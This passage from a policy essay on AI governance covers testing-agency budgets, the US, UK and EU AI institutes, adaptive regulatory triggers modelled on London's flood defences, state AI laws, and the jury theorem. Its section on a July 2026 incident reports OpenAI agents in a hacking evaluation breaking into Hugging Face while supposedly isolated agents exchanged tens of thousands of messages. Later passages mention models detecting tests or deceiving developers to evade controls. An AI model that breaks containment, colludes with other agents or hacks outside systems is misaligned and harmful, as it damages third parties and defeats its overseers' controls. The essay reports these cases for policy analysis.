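Suppose a testing agency costs $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in all, and *V* is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. If *p* is 5%, the agency is worth its cost as long as *d* exceeds 0.02 percentage points. For the benefit to be a thousand times the cost, *d* would have to be 20 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one agency. Someone who values a good transition a thousand times as much would need a *d* of only 0.02 points for the same ratio.

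So an agency of this size looks worth its cost under a wide range of assumptions. But the calculation covers only the first billion dollars, and a finance minister also needs to know what the next billion would add. If only a few hundred people can test the most advanced models well, a budget a hundred times larger would mostly raise their salaries. Watney makes a similar point about philanthropy, where he expects a shortage of people rather than money.

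The calculation also leaves out the chance of doing harm. An agency might reassure the public about an unsafe system, or lose a company's secrets to a spy. If a measure is as likely to backfire as to help, and by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero however much is at stake. Winter and Bullock limit their claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but most of the difficulty is in identifying those measures.

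The earlier model of acting now or waiting limits how much capacity can be worth. It assumed a 20% chance of danger and a cost of 10 units for restricting AI. A government with no warning system that faced a harm of 1,000 would restrict now and lose 10. With a warning system that never failed, it could wait and restrict only if warned, for an expected loss of 2. Perfect capacity is therefore worth at most 8 units, even if the harm is a million, because the government can always restrict now. If restriction costs 100, the limit rises to 80. So the case for very high spending depends on restrictions being very costly or ineffective, as Winter and Bullock believe, as well as on the danger being large.

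Political capital is scarcer than money. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and a party that uses its influence on an AI agency has less left for hospitals or a different AI law. None of this is a reason to oppose the sums now under discussion in Washington, which range from $20 million to about $100 million a year.

### What each kind of capacity makes possible

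In an emergency, a government that knows little about AI companies can either trust them all or try to stop them all. The measures that Winter and Bullock recommend would give it more precise options.

Officials can learn from company reports which developer has a problem. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency rules, which make companies publish information, from reporting rules, which make them send it to an agency. Outsiders can check what a company publishes, but the company will reveal more to an agency that can keep the information secret. The laws in California and New York mostly require publication. The European Union's code of practice calls for more detail, including a report on how each model complies with the company's safety framework, though companies don't always have to send these documents to the regulator. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule,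 which Winter and Bullock say would have amounted to about five companies each sending an email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but didn't oppose the idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

Whistleblower protection helps officials find out whether the reports are true. California already protects employees who report that their company has broken the law, but an AI company could endanger the public without breaking any law. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, for example, found thousands of unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal. A newer California law protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to deal with those risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone at an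 AI company who told the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, whether or not the company had broken the law.

Independent evaluation gives the government evidence that doesn't come from the company. The government could use that evidence to delay one model and let others go ahead. Evaluators can be officials or private organisations such as METR. Watney also proposes an observatory that would use enormous amounts of computing power to find out how far the best models can be pushed on dangerous tasks. If the observatory discovered in March what ordinary criminals would be able to do in December, hospitals and banks would have nine months to prepare.

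Governments need expert staff to use all this information, and Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important part of the programme. They want governments to employ more experts than they currently need, so that some are in reserve. Companies can pay many times a government salary. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, cites ten-figure offers by Meta. Governments can't match that, but the United States could set up a reserve corps of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency, and the EU could resist pressure to balance its hiring by nationality. Watney wants engineers to be able to move from AI companies into public service and back, with rapid security clearance. He notes that many of the best researchers were born abroad and have no quick way to get clearance.

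If a company finds that an unreleased model is dangerous, it can hold the model back while others prepare. This works only if no foreign state has already stolen the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run it. Winter and Bullock want the government to write voluntary security standards and make compliance a condition of federal contracts.

Crisis exercises, which aren't on their list, serve the same purpose. RAND's games let officials practise decisions that nobody has yet had to make. If a game exposes a gap in the law, Congress can fix it before a crisis, when it can still hold hearings and listen to opponents.

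### Watney's institutions

Watney applies the same idea to a wider range of institutions. He wants them to be both wise, meaning that they judge well under uncertainty and know how they might be wrong, and capable, meaning that they have the legal authority, money and skill to do what they decide. Besides the observatory and the talent reserve, he proposes:

- more staff and expertise for Congress, partly so that it can supervise how the executive branch uses AI;
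- a range of private auditors that can assess AI companies' risks faster than government can;
- an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, for AI accidents and near misses;
- journals and think tanks across the political spectrum that can work out what AI means for their own traditions;
- research organisations that speed up defensive technologies, such as better cybersecurity.

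Timing is central to Watney's case because American policy often stays the same for years and then changes all at once. The Soviet launch of Sputnik led within a year to NASA, DARPA and a national education law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act and created the Department of Homeland Security. Watney expects at least one such moment for AI, and thinks legislators will then use whatever proposals are available. He wants people to have drafted and debated better ones by then, with supporters in both parties, so that the next administration doesn't undo the resulting policies.

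This account of how laws get made is plausible, but it could worry supporters of democracy. If a small group of experts and funders writes a proposal in advance and Congress adopts it in a panic, it will have had less public debate than an ordinary bill. Watney's remedy is a broad coalition. Publishing the drafts now would also help, because opponents could attack them before an emergency.

He admits that there may be no time for the usual decade of trial and error, so he suggests that new institutions could start outside government and join it later, or that two or three could pursue the same mission by different methods. These are sensible experiments, but a private body that joins the government later will have made its early choices without any elected official responsible for them.

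### The institutes in Washington, London and Brussels

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and manages voluntary testing agreements with companies, is the American body closest to what Winter and Bullock have in mind. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more support, gives NIST's budget as $1.85 billion. CAISI gets $10 million of that, or about half a percent.

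On 25 June 2026 the House science committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The vote was unanimous, and the bill would provide $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about five times as much, but he withdrew an amendment for $100 million, saying nobody could yet know the exact amount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives another reason for the low figure, a procedural rule that caps such bills at a limit set by the committee in charge of spending.

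| Institute | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, regular funding in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | $10 million |
| CAISI in 2026, with half of a two-year loan | $15 million |
| CAISI under the House bill | $20 million |
| CAISI able to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan (Watney's estimate) | $84 million |
| CAISI's eventual needs (Obernolte's estimate) | About $100 million |
| Britain's AISI (implied by Transformer and Bullock) | About $90–100 million |

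Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and Bullock puts it at ten times. The ratios roughly agree if Transformer includes the loan in CAISI's funding and Bullock doesn't, since six times $15 million is $90 million and ten times $10 million is $100 million. CAISI's next budget is uncertain because Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, as The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports.

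AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Watney's employer. Neither institute can give orders to a company, but AISI appears to have more influence. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their recent models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

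CAISI's trouble has been political as well as financial. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI had apparently tested the model only days before the government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and its head had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among advisers and business leaders with access to the president. CAISI already has some of the best technical staff in Washington, so better testing alone would not have changed the decision.

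The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. It is part of the European Commission, which under the EU's AI Act can demand documents from the companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order them off the market and fine the companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Act set these powers to begin in August 2026. But most of the leading companies are American, and Winter and Bullock report that the EU, like the United States, is struggling to hire experts. The Office may therefore have too few people who know what to look for when inspecting a model.

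### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 an accident at OpenAI tested how quickly information about a dangerous system reaches the people who need it. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could hack. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's August technical report says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced this the next day. On 22 July Obernolte told a House hearing that the incident showed how urgent CAISI's work was, FedScoop reports. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

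So the victim knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI knew that its agents had carried it out. A law requiring companies to report such incidents within 24 hours would have made little difference, because the deadline would have been 21 July, the day OpenAI announced the news anyway. Whistleblower protection wouldn't have helped either until an employee had something to report. It would be better to have an agency that hears from victims as well as developers and can ask every AI company to search its records after an unexplained attack. Watney's accident board could do this if it had the power to make companies answer.

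The attack also complicates the case for more testing, because it began in a test. An observatory that tested the strongest models to their limits would need much better containment than OpenAI had. Watney's claim that there is "essentially no downside" to a well-funded CAISI is nearly right for an office that studies trends, but less so for one that runs dangerous models.

### Objections

An agency with the capacity to regulate may look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock accept that they can't rule this out, but reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies and that their proposals, such as reporting rules and better hiring, are hard to abuse. That reply covers only their milder proposals. They also want regulators to have flexible legal authority, including rules that take effect when a stated condition is met, and these powers could be used too eagerly. If governments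 adopted only the milder proposals, they would learn about a danger without the power to stop it, and in the earlier model a warning that nobody can act on has no value. Supporters of capacity therefore have to defend some power to intervene. The later discussion of emergency powers covers how governments might abuse it.

Critics can also say that the programme suits the AI companies. It places little burden on them and postpones binding rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported a larger role for CAISI. Industries under threat of regulation have often called for more research first, as Casper and colleagues showed with tobacco. Winter and Bullock would answer that stricter rules will work better if informed people write them, and that people can keep campaigning for such rules in the meantime. They also oppose a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have freed the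 companies from many rules and which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025. They argue that Congress should override state laws only once it has decided what should replace them.

Building capacity first is most dangerous when legislators give up existing rules to get it. According to Transformer, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan drafted a larger bill that would give CAISI $100 million but override more state law than most Democrats would accept. If a bill like this passed, the public would gain a better-informed federal agency but lose some existing state rules. The value of that trade would depend on whether Congress acted on the agency's findings, and voters would have reason to doubt that it would, given how rarely Congress passes laws.

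Some people think private organisations could do most of this work. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has proposed a system in which the government licenses private regulators and AI companies choose among them, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have separately proposed a similar one. Private regulators can change their methods quickly and may find it easier to hire experts and use AI tools. But companies that choose their own regulator may prefer a lenient one, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Winter and Bullock point out that both proposals rely on a competent government office to revoke the licences of regulators that are too soft, so private regulation needs public capacity too. A group of companies also can't force a competitor to follow its standards. The bill by Obernolte and Trahan shows how weak a licensing system could be, since it would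 require the leading companies to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

A commenter on Bullock's article raised a more basic problem, which is that the programme deals mainly with building the capacity to act, while deciding when to use it is a separate matter. Winter and Bullock concede that people won't all agree on when AI is dangerous enough to regulate. They hope that better information will give society time to choose "in a democratically legitimate way". But an official who believes the chance of catastrophe is 5% and one who believes it is 60% could read the same CAISI report and still disagree about whether to stop a project. More information might not resolve their disagreement, for the reasons discussed earlier.

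Meanwhile, whoever holds power when the report arrives will decide, as the president's advisers did with Mythos and Fable. The public can vote out the president who listened to those advisers, but it had no say in what evidence would justify blocking a model, and it can't easily judge the decision if the assessments are secret. Before the next case, a legislature could require CAISI to publish its findings, except for details that would help an attacker, and specify in law which findings oblige the government to respond and who must do it.

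## Rules that change when set conditions are met

A doctor who can't tell whether an infection needs antibiotics may send the patient home with a prescription and tell him to start the pills if his fever passes 39 degrees. An adaptive policy works in much the same way. Policymakers design it to change as evidence arrives, and they decide in advance which observable conditions, called triggers, will start a set response or a review. If legislators did this for AI, they could debate what evidence would justify halting a project before anyone had to decide in a hurry.

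### How an adaptive policy works

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, set out a method for planning under deep uncertainty. They try it on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies fresh water to large parts of the Netherlands. The method comes down to six tasks:

1. Set an objective that people can check. For the lake, the plan succeeds if there are no floods for 100 years and water runs short no more than about once a decade.
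2. Take the first actions. These include whatever the situation already requires, and whatever will keep later choices open. The current policy for the lake would probably work for about 30 years, and modest improvements would add about ten more.
3. Choose what to monitor. For the lake, this could include the sea level, the flow of the rivers and the demand for water.
4. Fix triggers, which are the values at which the plan has to change.
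5. Prepare the responses. Some correct the plan or defend it against a problem, and others take advantage of good news. If the plan's main assumptions have failed, the response is to start the analysis again.
6. Review the whole plan as evidence comes in.

Each policy has a tipping point, where it stops meeting the objective. Haasnoot and colleagues call the date when this happens the policy's "sell-by date". It comes sooner if the climate changes quickly, so planners can't know it exactly. They only need a rough range, such as 40 to 60 years from now.

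The planners then draw a map like that of an underground railway. Each line stands for a policy and ends at that policy's tipping point, and stations mark where the government can switch to another policy. The map also shows which choices rule out others. For example, if the Dutch prevented floods by building large pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, they couldn't raise the lake to store more water for dry summers.

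People with different values will prefer different routes. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest keeping two to four routes open for as long as possible. A divided legislature could do the same by passing the early steps that several routes share and postponing the choice between those routes.

The evidence for the method is limited. Haasnoot and colleagues greatly simplified the Dutch case and offer it only as an illustration. They also quote an older warning that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, or learn much from watching a single plan without comparing it with another.

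### London's flood defences

London has used a plan of this kind, Thames Estuary 2100, since 2012. After a flood in 1953, Britain took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and the defences around it (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008, *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*). The barrier is a row of gates across the river that close against storm tides. GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024) estimates that another major change to the defences would take 20 to 30 years. London therefore can't wait until the water is too high to start building, but it would waste a lot of money if it built now for the worst forecast and the sea rose slowly.

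The plan ties each set of works to a measurement, and London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the limits. An "extreme level" here is a water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year, measured in metres above a national reference height.

| Measurement | Limit | Work to finish before the limit is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Closures of the barrier, yearly average | 50 | Raise the walls upstream by 0.5 m, and later by another 0.5 m |
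| Extreme level at Southend, near the sea | 5.24 m | Raise the defences downstream by 0.3 or 0.6 m |
| Extreme level at the barrier | 6.5 m | Improve or replace the barrier, and raise the defences downstream by another 1 to 1.5 m |

Closures are limited so that engineers have time to maintain the gates. Higher walls upstream would let the operators leave the gates open on more high tides, which would bring the number of closures down again.

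The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier, from improving the present one to building a new one with locks. Four of them have very similar costs and benefits. The agency will choose by 2040, and the chosen option has to be working by 2070. Until it chooses, the agency wants to secure rights to the land that each option would need, which means paying to keep the options open. The plan ties its deadlines to sea level, so if the sea rises faster than expected, the deadlines will move but the heights of the defences will not.

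Officials check the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. In the first full update, the agency brought the deadline for raising London's walls forward from 2065 to 2050 because of a new simulation of how often the barrier will have to close. The simulation, described in Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, accounts for tidal cycles and storm surges as well as the rising sea. The agency also moved the choice of barrier from 2050 to 2040 and now allows 10 to 15 years, instead of five, to plan the works downstream, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The planners had been too optimistic about the sea and about how fast they could work, and the update let them correct both errors decades before they mattered.

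### Why a trigger must come before the harm

Ramsbottom and Reeder work backwards from the harm to find out when officials have to decide. Suppose an indicator now stands at *x*, rises by *v* a year and does harm when it reaches *X*. The harm is (*X* − *x*)/*v* years away. If the response takes *L* years, officials have to start it while at least *L* years remain, so the trigger can be no higher than

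*T* = *X* − *vL*.

Suppose closures of the barrier rise by one a year and the walls take 15 years to plan and raise. The limit is 50 closures, so work has to begin at 35. If planners wrongly believed the walls would take five years, they would begin at 45 and finish ten years late. Because *v* and *L* are both uncertain, Ramsbottom and Reeder recommend deciding earlier than the best estimate suggests.

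Some AI indicators have been growing exponentially, which makes the problem much harder. If an indicator doubles every *D* months and the response takes *L* months, the formula becomes

*T* = *X* × 2^(−*L*/*D*).

Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before AI systems reach a time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month. The table shows when the government would have to start, using METR's older and newer estimates of the doubling time.

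| Time the response takes | Start at, if horizons double every 7 months | Start at, if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 119 hours | 90 hours |
| 1 year | 49 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 years | 4.5 hours | 9 minutes |

A government that needs three years to pass a law, hire inspectors and write standards would have to start when AI systems can barely do a nine-minute task, and few legislators would see any reason to. If it already had the law and the inspectors, it could set the trigger at 90-hour tasks, when it would know far more and so have fewer false alarms. This is perhaps the best argument for building capacity early, as Radical Optionality proposes.

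The response time also has to include the time it takes to notice that a condition has been met. Anyone can read a tide gauge, but a company may take weeks to test a new model and longer to tell the government what it found. With horizons already at about 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach the 160-hour level in about seven months, too soon for a safeguard that takes a year to put in place.

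Very early triggers will sometimes set off a response that turns out to be unnecessary. A government can limit the harm by matching the size of the response to the strength of the evidence, as London does by securing land first, choosing a design later and building only after that. For AI, an early trigger might require a company to report more often, a later one might require an outside inspection, and only the last might require the company to stop training.

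### Four legal tools

Legislators can use four tools to make a law change over time. They differ most in what happens if the legislature does nothing more.

| Tool | How it works | If the legislature then does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | A stated condition starts a stated response | The response begins |
| Sunset clause | The law expires on a set date | The rule ends |
| Scheduled review | Officials report by a set date | The rule stays as it is |
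| Updatable definition | An agency may change a term or number in the law | The agency decides |

Sunset clauses suit rules that legislators would regret making permanent, such as a halt to AI training. But letting a law expire by default can also produce bad results. In 1994 Congress banned some assault weapons for ten years, and the ban expired in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. In 2001 Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act to expire after four years, then made most of them permanent. So a sunset clause guarantees another vote only if somebody wants the law to continue, and even then legislators may not reconsider it much.

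### The laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act contains an if-then rule with a threshold that officials can update. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The developer then has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. It can also argue that its model is an exception.

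The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects within three months. This power lasts five years and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes it. The Commission must also review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk AI begin once it had confirmed that the necessary technical standards were ready. Legislators instead set fixed dates, December 2027 and August 2028, in amendments that took effect in July 2026. Companies can prepare more easily for a fixed date than for a decision that officials might make at any time, but the duties could now begin before the standards are ready.

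California relies more on the companies to set their own triggers. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each has to publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could be catastrophic and what it will do about it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill doesn't prescribe particular standards for this. But if a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

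SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers. The department must look for definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a developer determine before training whether the law will apply. It can't make the changes itself, so an outdated definition will stay in force until legislators replace it.

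New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it than when it became law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the changes replaced much of the text with language like California's.

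The amended RAISE Act, published as Senate Bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), drops the prohibition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new fines of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

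New York still gives developers less time than California to report a critical safety incident, 72 hours rather than 15 days. It also has a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make whatever rules it needs to carry out the law, which DWT contrasts with California's approach. From 2028 the office will also recommend amendments each year. It could probably use its rules to specify what a good report contains, but only the legislature could change the 10²⁶ figure, because it is in the statute.

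Neither state's reporting trigger would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face in July. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or at least a billion dollars of damage. A company also has to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages when the company thought it had isolated them from one another. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that would count, and if it didn't, the 72-hour deadline wouldn't apply.

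Both laws could also lose force for political reasons. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and DWT warns that these two could be prime targets.

### How a fixed number ages

California came close to adopting a less flexible law. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation.

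The price of computing has tended to fall, and developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less of it. Suppose the price halves every two years, and the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After four years, a model as capable as one that cost $100 million would need a sixteenth of the computing, at a quarter of the price per unit. It would cost about $1.6 million, so the law would not cover it. The adjustment for inflation would widen the gap slightly, because it raises the threshold while the cost of a dangerous model falls.

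A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many companies. If companies keep spending more on training, a threshold that covered three in 2024 might cover thirty by 2030, including some whose models are years behind the best. The law would then burden companies that legislators never meant to regulate, while missing a small company with a cheaper and more dangerous method.

New York's first bill used the same two numbers and tried to close one of the gaps. It also covered models made by distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million. But it counted only the final training run when calculating the cost. The current laws in both states also count later training, such as fine-tuning, and no longer use training cost as a test.

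Under the revenue test for large developers, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell would escape the heavier duties, even if its model were the most capable in the world. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may then need to legislate again.

### How triggers fail

Unlike a tide, AI development can change in response to being measured. A company can avoid a rule by stopping training just short of 10²⁶ operations, and an AI model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. A measure can also stop working without any deception, as when the strongest models passed too many of METR's tasks for the results to be reliable. Regulators can reduce the problem by using several indicators, since a model that stays below a computing threshold may still do well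 on a hacking test. They should also treat the loss of a good measurement as a trigger in itself, because not knowing whether a model has passed the danger level is a poor reason to let the project continue as usual.

People can also move the threshold. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It removed that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

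A one-sided pause may only put a less careful developer in front, which is a serious argument for withdrawing the pledge. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to stop is most valuable when a company has the most to lose by stopping. The public had no part in making the pledge or withdrawing it. California's law wouldn't prevent such a change, since a company that materially modifies its framework only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

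Moving a threshold isn't always a bad sign. In 2008 the Thames planners assumed that the barrier could cope with 70 closures a year. A public body responsible for the flood defences later made the rule stricter by reducing the limit to 50. A legislature could allow companies to tighten their own thresholds at any time but require a regulator's approval to loosen them.

Third, a trigger can fail by firing before anyone has prepared the response. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability, the highest of which is Critical. The 2025 edition didn't specify the safeguards a Critical model would need, but it said OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified them.

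OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, on 5 February 2026. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet strengthened controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company classed Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests for help with hacking, and it limited the full abilities to a small group of testers.

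Under its trigger, OpenAI paused some work and limited access to the most dangerous abilities, which it might not have done without a written rule. But it had less than seven months between the two levels to prepare, and it was still strengthening the controls when it suspected that the model had already crossed the threshold. OpenAI also wrote the definition, ran the tests and decided which restrictions were enough, and outsiders who thought the release was too early could not stop it.

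Sometimes a rule's condition is met and nobody has to act. A 2003 law requires the trustees of Medicare, the American health programme for older people, to issue a warning when they project that general taxes will have to cover too much of its costs. The president is then supposed to send Congress a proposal to fix the problem. President Bush sent one in 2008, but Congress didn't pass it. The warnings continued under President Obama, who sent no proposals. The measurement worked, but neither the president nor Congress faced any consequence for ignoring the warnings. California's yearly recommendations could be ignored too, since the legislature doesn't have to vote on them.

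### Who gets to change the rules

Letting an agency change the rules without waiting for legislators could make updates faster, but it can also shift power from an elected legislature to officials whom voters can't remove directly. A regulator with technical staff could lower a computing threshold within weeks of learning about a cheaper way to train dangerous models. But the agency would also decide who has to obey the law, because it would set the threshold. If it lowered the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²³, the law might cover many small companies and university laboratories that no legislator had voted to regulate. If it raised the threshold to 10²⁸, it could exempt nearly everyone, perhaps under pressure from the industry or the White House.

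American courts allow Congress to delegate such decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The phrase comes from a 1928 Supreme Court case that upheld a law telling the president to adjust tariffs when he found that they didn't make up for the difference between American and foreign production costs. Since 1935, the Court hasn't struck down any federal statute for giving the executive too much discretion. In 2025 it upheld a broad delegation to the agency that sets fees for a telecommunications fund.

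The Court has tightened other limits. In 2022 it ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. So an agency couldn't safely rely on a vague instruction to "keep AI safe" to halt a major training run. If Congress wants an agency to have that power, it will probably have to say so and describe when officials may use it. These rulings therefore favour explicit triggers, but they apply to federal agencies, and California and New York have their own constitutional rules.

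### Approving triggers in advance

Supporters of adaptive rules can reply that legislators keep control if they approve the triggers beforehand and can veto changes. Advance approval answers part of the objection. A legislature could name the indicator, the response and how far the agency may move the threshold, say between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Its members would then have voted on the most intrusive version of the rule, and voters would know whom to blame for it. This gives the policy better authorisation than a bill Congress passes in a panic, and a later majority could still repeal it.

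These rules work less well for dangers that nobody has foreseen. When a legislature approves a response to AI hacking, it doesn't also approve a response to an AI system that manipulates elections. If it tries to cover every possibility with a phrase such as "any serious threat", it has delegated the whole decision. A trigger that forces a review works better for surprises. For example, if three independent evaluators reported a serious danger that the law doesn't cover, the legislature would have to hold a public vote within 30 days on whether to respond.

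The legislative veto is harder to arrange, at least in the United States. Congress used to write laws that let one or both of its chambers cancel an agency's decision, until the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that this was unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution and send it to the president. A president who supports the agency's rule can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Congress created a faster procedure for these resolutions in 1996 and used it to overturn one rule in the first 20 years.

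The EU's arrangement is stronger because either the Parliament or the Council can block a change. But each change is delayed for the three months they have to object, and they can extend this to six. At the faster of METR's two rates, AI time horizons would grow by about 80% in three months and more than triple in six. The response time has to include the veto period, so the trigger has to come earlier.

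A sunset clause could give Congress much of the control it lost when the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983. The statute could let the agency's change take effect at once but expire after 180 days unless Congress passed it into law. The president couldn't keep the change in force without Congress, and the agency wouldn't have to wait for permission in an emergency. But Congress passes few laws, so a sensible restriction might expire because of an unrelated dispute, such as one over the budget.

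Legislators therefore have to choose which mistake they would rather risk. If a change lasts until Congress repeals it, an agency can impose a bad rule that a president then protects by vetoing its repeal. If a change expires unless Congress votes to keep it, the country can lose a good rule because Congress fails to act. The choice could reasonably depend on what the rule does. A duty to report more often adds little burden and could continue by default. An order to stop a company's training is a much greater use of power, so it makes sense to require a vote to continue it, even though a mistaken lapse could be dangerous.

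A trigger of 16 hours instead of 90 gives more protection against a slow government but interferes with more harmless projects. Scientists can estimate both effects, but how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one late response is a value judgement, which legislators should have to defend to voters. That requirement will do little to hold legislators accountable unless voters can assess the defence even when scientists disagree.

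## Whether citizens can judge what experts dispute

Sceptics doubt that voters can judge whether a legislature has set the right triggers for halting an AI project. Most people have never read a safety report on an AI model, and the specialists who have read them disagree. If citizens cannot judge such matters at all, they can still vote a government out, but they will have no good reason to prefer one party's AI policy to another's.

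### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for trusting a large public comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a group has to choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability *p*, which is more than one half, and the votes are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance is

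Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where *k* is the number of voters who are right and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick them.

If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and with 1,001 such voters, less than 0.1% of the time. A large public whose members do slightly worse than a coin toss is almost certain to be wrong.

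A small group of experts may judge better or worse than the public. If five independent experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. A majority of 101 independent citizens who are each right 60% of the time would do better, at about 98%. If each citizen is right only 52% of the time, their majority is right about 66% of the time, which is worse than the experts. Nobody can say which case applies to superintelligence, because there are no past votes on it to check.

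The assumption that voters make mistakes independently is a bigger problem. Citizens who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they watched the same news. Suppose the evidence that everyone sees is misleading 30% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time when the evidence is sound and 40% of the time when it is misleading, which is 54% overall. If the votes were independent, a majority of 101 such voters would be right about 79% of the time, and a majority of a million would hardly ever be wrong. Because the voters all see the same evidence, a majority of the 101 is right only about 69% of the time, and even a million voters can't do better than 70%, since adding voters doesn't make the evidence any less misleading.

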